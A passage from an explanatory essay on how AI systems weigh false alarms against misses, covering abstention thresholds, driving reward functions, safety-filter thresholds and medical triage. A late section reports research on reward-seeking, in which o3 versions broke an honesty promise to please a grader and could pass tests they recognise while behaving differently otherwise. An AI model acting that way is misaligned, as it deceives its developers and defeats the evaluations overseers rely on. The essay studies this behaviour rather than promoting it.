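One objection is that benchmarks don't determine how a model behaves. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions even though accuracy scoring gave no credit for declining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that, when the prompt mentioned no threshold, Google's Gemma 3 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. Abstaining at that point amounts to treating a wrong answer as roughly 0.6 times as bad as withholding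 a right one. The result weakens the claim that grading explains hallucination, because grading alone would lead to a threshold of 0%. It also supports the broader point, since Gemma had a threshold that researchers could find only by experiment.

### Whether a stated penalty changes the answers

Kalai and colleagues tested the remedy in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

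In the same experiment, the researchers added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a safeguard that reduced errors in all four models.

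Smaller models did worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold, though someone who saw only the 91% could easily have concluded that they were following the rule.

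Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The model estimated the chance that its answer was right, software corrected that estimate using questions with known answers, and the answer counted only if the corrected estimate was above the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than simply inviting the model to abstain. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they use a risk score calibrated on other patients.

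### Reward functions that prefer a crash

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. A reward function sets how much each outcome earns. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Driving software isn't general-purpose AI, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The driving rewards are also simple enough for outsiders to work out what they imply.

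The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed the higher total reward.

They then worked out how often each reward function would let a car crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −400 for crashing halfway. If p is the chance of arriving, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

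100 × p − 400 × (1 − p) = 0, so p = 80%

That is four completed trips for each crash. On a 10-kilometre route, the car would drive 40 kilometres on the completed trips and 5 on the failed one, so this reward function allows one crash every 45 kilometres.

A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would, and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine published functions. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter, but the other eight are hard to excuse.

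The designers very probably did not want cars like this. They seem to have chosen their numbers by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward function until the car drove acceptably. Philadelphia's probation leaders similarly gave up their 10:1 ratio after seeing how many people it flagged. Some evaluations of language models have also moved away from plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report whose "net score" subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

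Knox and colleagues explain how revising an objective after seeing its results can go wrong. If the penalty for crashing is high, a car that drives badly early in training may learn never to move. The designers can get it moving by cutting the penalty, but the lower penalty then reflects how badly the car drives at that stage rather than how bad a crash is, so it should rise again as the car improves.

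The researchers accept revisions when watching the car changes the designers' view of what good driving is. To make training easier, they suggest recording the true penalty and starting with a lower, temporary one that rises to the true level. An agency does much the same when it records both its preferred ratio and its staffing limit.

### One model for several kinds of user

Many chatbots have safety filters that refuse requests for help with things like building a weapon or breaking into a computer. These filters are classifiers, so refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and answering a harmful one is a false negative.

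A filter may need to treat two users differently because they differ in how likely they are to intend harm or in how much harm a refusal would do. Suppose that helping an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, so the filter should refuse when the chance of harmful intent is above about 0.1%. When an anonymous user asks how to exploit a software flaw, that chance might be 0.5%, so the filter should refuse. When a vetted security team asks the same question, the chance might be 0.01%, so the filter should answer. Refusing the team may also do ten times as much harm, because it delays the repair of a dangerous flaw. Helping an attacker is then only 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless request from the team, so the team's threshold rises to about 1%.

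In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Vetted organisations are less likely to misuse the answers, and they lose more when the model refuses. Either reason could justify treating them differently.

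Medical uses can also call for different thresholds. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how well language models sort patients in Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under several sets of penalties. One set assumes hospitals have plenty of room, and the penalty for treating an emergency at the local clinic is 50 points. Another assumes hospitals are nearly full, and the penalty is 8 points for an unnecessary emergency referral and only moderate for a missed emergency. A cautious model could rank first under one set and last under the other.

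The evidence so far suggests that stating the costs in the prompt is not enough for a chatbot to weigh them correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models 11 cost ratios for classifying diabetes risk, in three phrasings. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded correctly to both kinds of cost. The researchers could recover each patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as an ordinary classifier could predict it, so the models contained the information but failed to combine it with the costs. These were Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which are well behind the best current ones. The stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did at least adjust in the right direction.

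Training might do better than prompting. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model that was told the penalty for errors responded only weakly. When penalties were high, models trained separately for each penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model that can follow any stated threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) leaves the threshold to the user instead. It trains a model to give a confidence figure with each answer, and rewards it for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. If the figures are well calibrated, a lawyer and a quiz player could apply different thresholds to the same answer.

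A more basic objection is that many users shouldn't choose their own threshold, because the two kinds of error harm different people, as they do with defendants and victims. If someone asks a chatbot how to break into a computer, a refusal harms the user, but the harm from an answer falls on strangers. Anyone can also claim in a prompt to be a security researcher, so the developer has to check who is asking.

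Setting different thresholds for different users is also of little use if a safeguard treats the same user inconsistently. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. One written case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-support banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description covered only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on how much danger the patient was in. In further tests with 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, the banner appeared for only 4.

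### Triage without a threshold

In Yu and colleagues' growth-hormone example, the boy, his doctor and his insurer could agree on what the drug would do and still want different decisions. If a chatbot recommends for or against the drug, its recommendation will suit some of them better than others, and the user won't see the threshold behind it.

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, can reveal such hidden weightings because researchers can count both kinds of error. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in cases where doctors had agreed on a single correct answer, 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses to emergencies recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, 83 recommended more care than necessary, usually a routine appointment.

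The first figure is alarming, but it comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool had no misses in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

The borderline cases reveal more about how ChatGPT Health weighs the two errors. Doctors had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for each of these cases, so medical knowledge alone couldn't settle the answer. When both an emergency visit and an appointment within 48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health recommended the appointment 73% of the time. A system that treated a missed emergency as far worse than a wasted trip would usually recommend the emergency visit. When the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, the share of borderline responses that changed level rose from 3% to 13%. Most of these responses stayed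 within the range that doctors accepted, but the balance of errors had shifted even though no one had changed a setting.

The main objection is that a missed emergency may come from a poor estimate of risk and not from giving misses too little weight. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted a warning sign in the patient's blood and then explained it away. A comparison of three other chatbots on questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, supports this objection:

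| | High-risk cases given too little urgency | All cases given too much urgency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 7.3% |

If the chatbots differed only in how they weighed the errors, the one with the fewest misses should have had the most false alarms. ChatGPT-5.5 had the fewest of both, so the chatbots probably differ mostly in accuracy.

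Comparisons with people are just as hard to interpret. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) reports an audit of 5.3 million American emergency visits in which staff rated the urgency of 3.3% of patients too low and 28.9% too high. Staff therefore made nearly nine false alarms for each miss, while the three chatbots made roughly as many false alarms as misses, or fewer. Nurses may well be more cautious than chatbots, but this ratio also depends on the patients and on how errors are defined, and both differ here.

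*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate a model's values from its probability estimates. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for its recommendation. If the model recommends emergency care whenever its estimate is 10% or more, but never at 5% or less, its recommendations imply that a missed emergency is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor could then see whether a chatbot misses emergencies because it underestimates the risk or because its threshold for recommending emergency care is too high.

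The method works only if the model bases its decision on the probability it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models do this. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, models kept answering questions on which they had expressed little confidence, even when prompted to use that confidence to decide whether to answer.

### Mistakes that nobody can list

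The classifier's formula still works in all of these examples because each involves a choice between two errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for allocating donor kidneys that either keeps a kidney in the normal waiting-list order or recommends offering it out of order so that it doesn't go to waste. The researchers count needlessly bypassing the list as half as bad as risking the loss of a kidney. The system therefore keeps the normal order if the chance of an early match is at least 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. When its uncertainty about that chance could change the decision, as happened for 6.5% of kidneys, it defers the case for further review.

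An agent told to "find a recipient for this kidney" could do far more than a classifier can. It could email surgeons, rewrite a patient's record or pretend to be a hospital. If a task takes ten steps, with only five options at each, there are almost ten million ways to carry it out. Nobody can assign a penalty to each one beforehand, and an action the designers didn't think of has no penalty.

Knox and colleagues list what a reward function for driving should cover, including progress, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' comfort and the effects on everyone outside. Leaving one out treats it as worthless, so a car with no reward for comfort may brake and accelerate violently. Even a complete list would need a ratio for each item, and the ratios may vary between cities and between the people affected.

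A missing cost is easy to notice when there are only two. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises in which a model must say whether a problem omits the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative, both or neither. No one could write the same exercise for an open-ended task, because there is no full list of costs to check against.

Designers of agents can still borrow from the kidney system by picking out particular actions, such as deleting files or spending money, and requiring a person's approval when the agent isn't sure enough. This turns one part of an open-ended task back into a choice with two possible errors, but it doesn't cover actions that nobody thought to pick out.

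### Systems that respond to the grader

Unlike a classifier, which gives an X-ray the same score whoever is checking, a trained agent may behave differently for different people. Reinforcement learning for language models relies on a grader, usually an automated process, to score the model's output. A model may learn what researchers call reward-seeking, which is doing what it predicts the grader will reward even when its developers want something else.

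Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

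Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. In both conditions the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the later version usually went against its developers.

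These figures may not hold for the chatbots that people use, because released models go through safety training and these versions hadn't. The measurements also cover mainly programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the invented documents influenced the models. The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't show how common the problem is after safety training.

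Classifiers also learn the wrong things. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Testing that classifier at a new hospital would reveal the problem, but a reward-seeking model could pass any test it recognises as a test and then behave differently when it detects no sign of grading.

This undermines two methods that work for classifiers. Auditors who examine decisions just above and below a threshold assume that the system treats audited cases like any others. Designers who revise an objective after bad results assume that the system will learn the new objective, but a reward-seeking model might learn only what the grader now checks.

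### How much two numbers can predict

One could argue that these differences make the history of classifiers more worrying. Philadelphia's department had only two kinds of error to weigh, yet its final ratio reflected staffing as well as values. Virginia's statute fixed a score whose meaning later changed, and hospitals could adopt Epic's sepsis alert without anyone stating a ratio. If institutions struggle to settle one ratio openly, they will probably do worse with the many trade-offs an agent makes.

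This is persuasive as a prediction about institutions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models are an example. According to Kalai and colleagues, they rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. That ranking is compatible with every confidence threshold between 0% and 100%, so it doesn't determine when a model should guess.

Many of the failures with classifiers came from not trying to write down a cost ratio for false alarms and missed cases. The panel behind the American statin guideline did try, and published a calculation that anyone can dispute. Writing down a ratio takes little work, so the fact that others haven't done it is poor evidence that they couldn't. But success with one ratio doesn't show that the same effort would be enough for an agent, whose designers don't know all the errors it could make.

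The reply also barely addresses reward-seeking. The later version of o3 had been given thousands of documents describing what its developers wanted, and it still usually did what it predicted the grader would reward. The result could have been the same even if its developers had agreed on every trade-off in advance.
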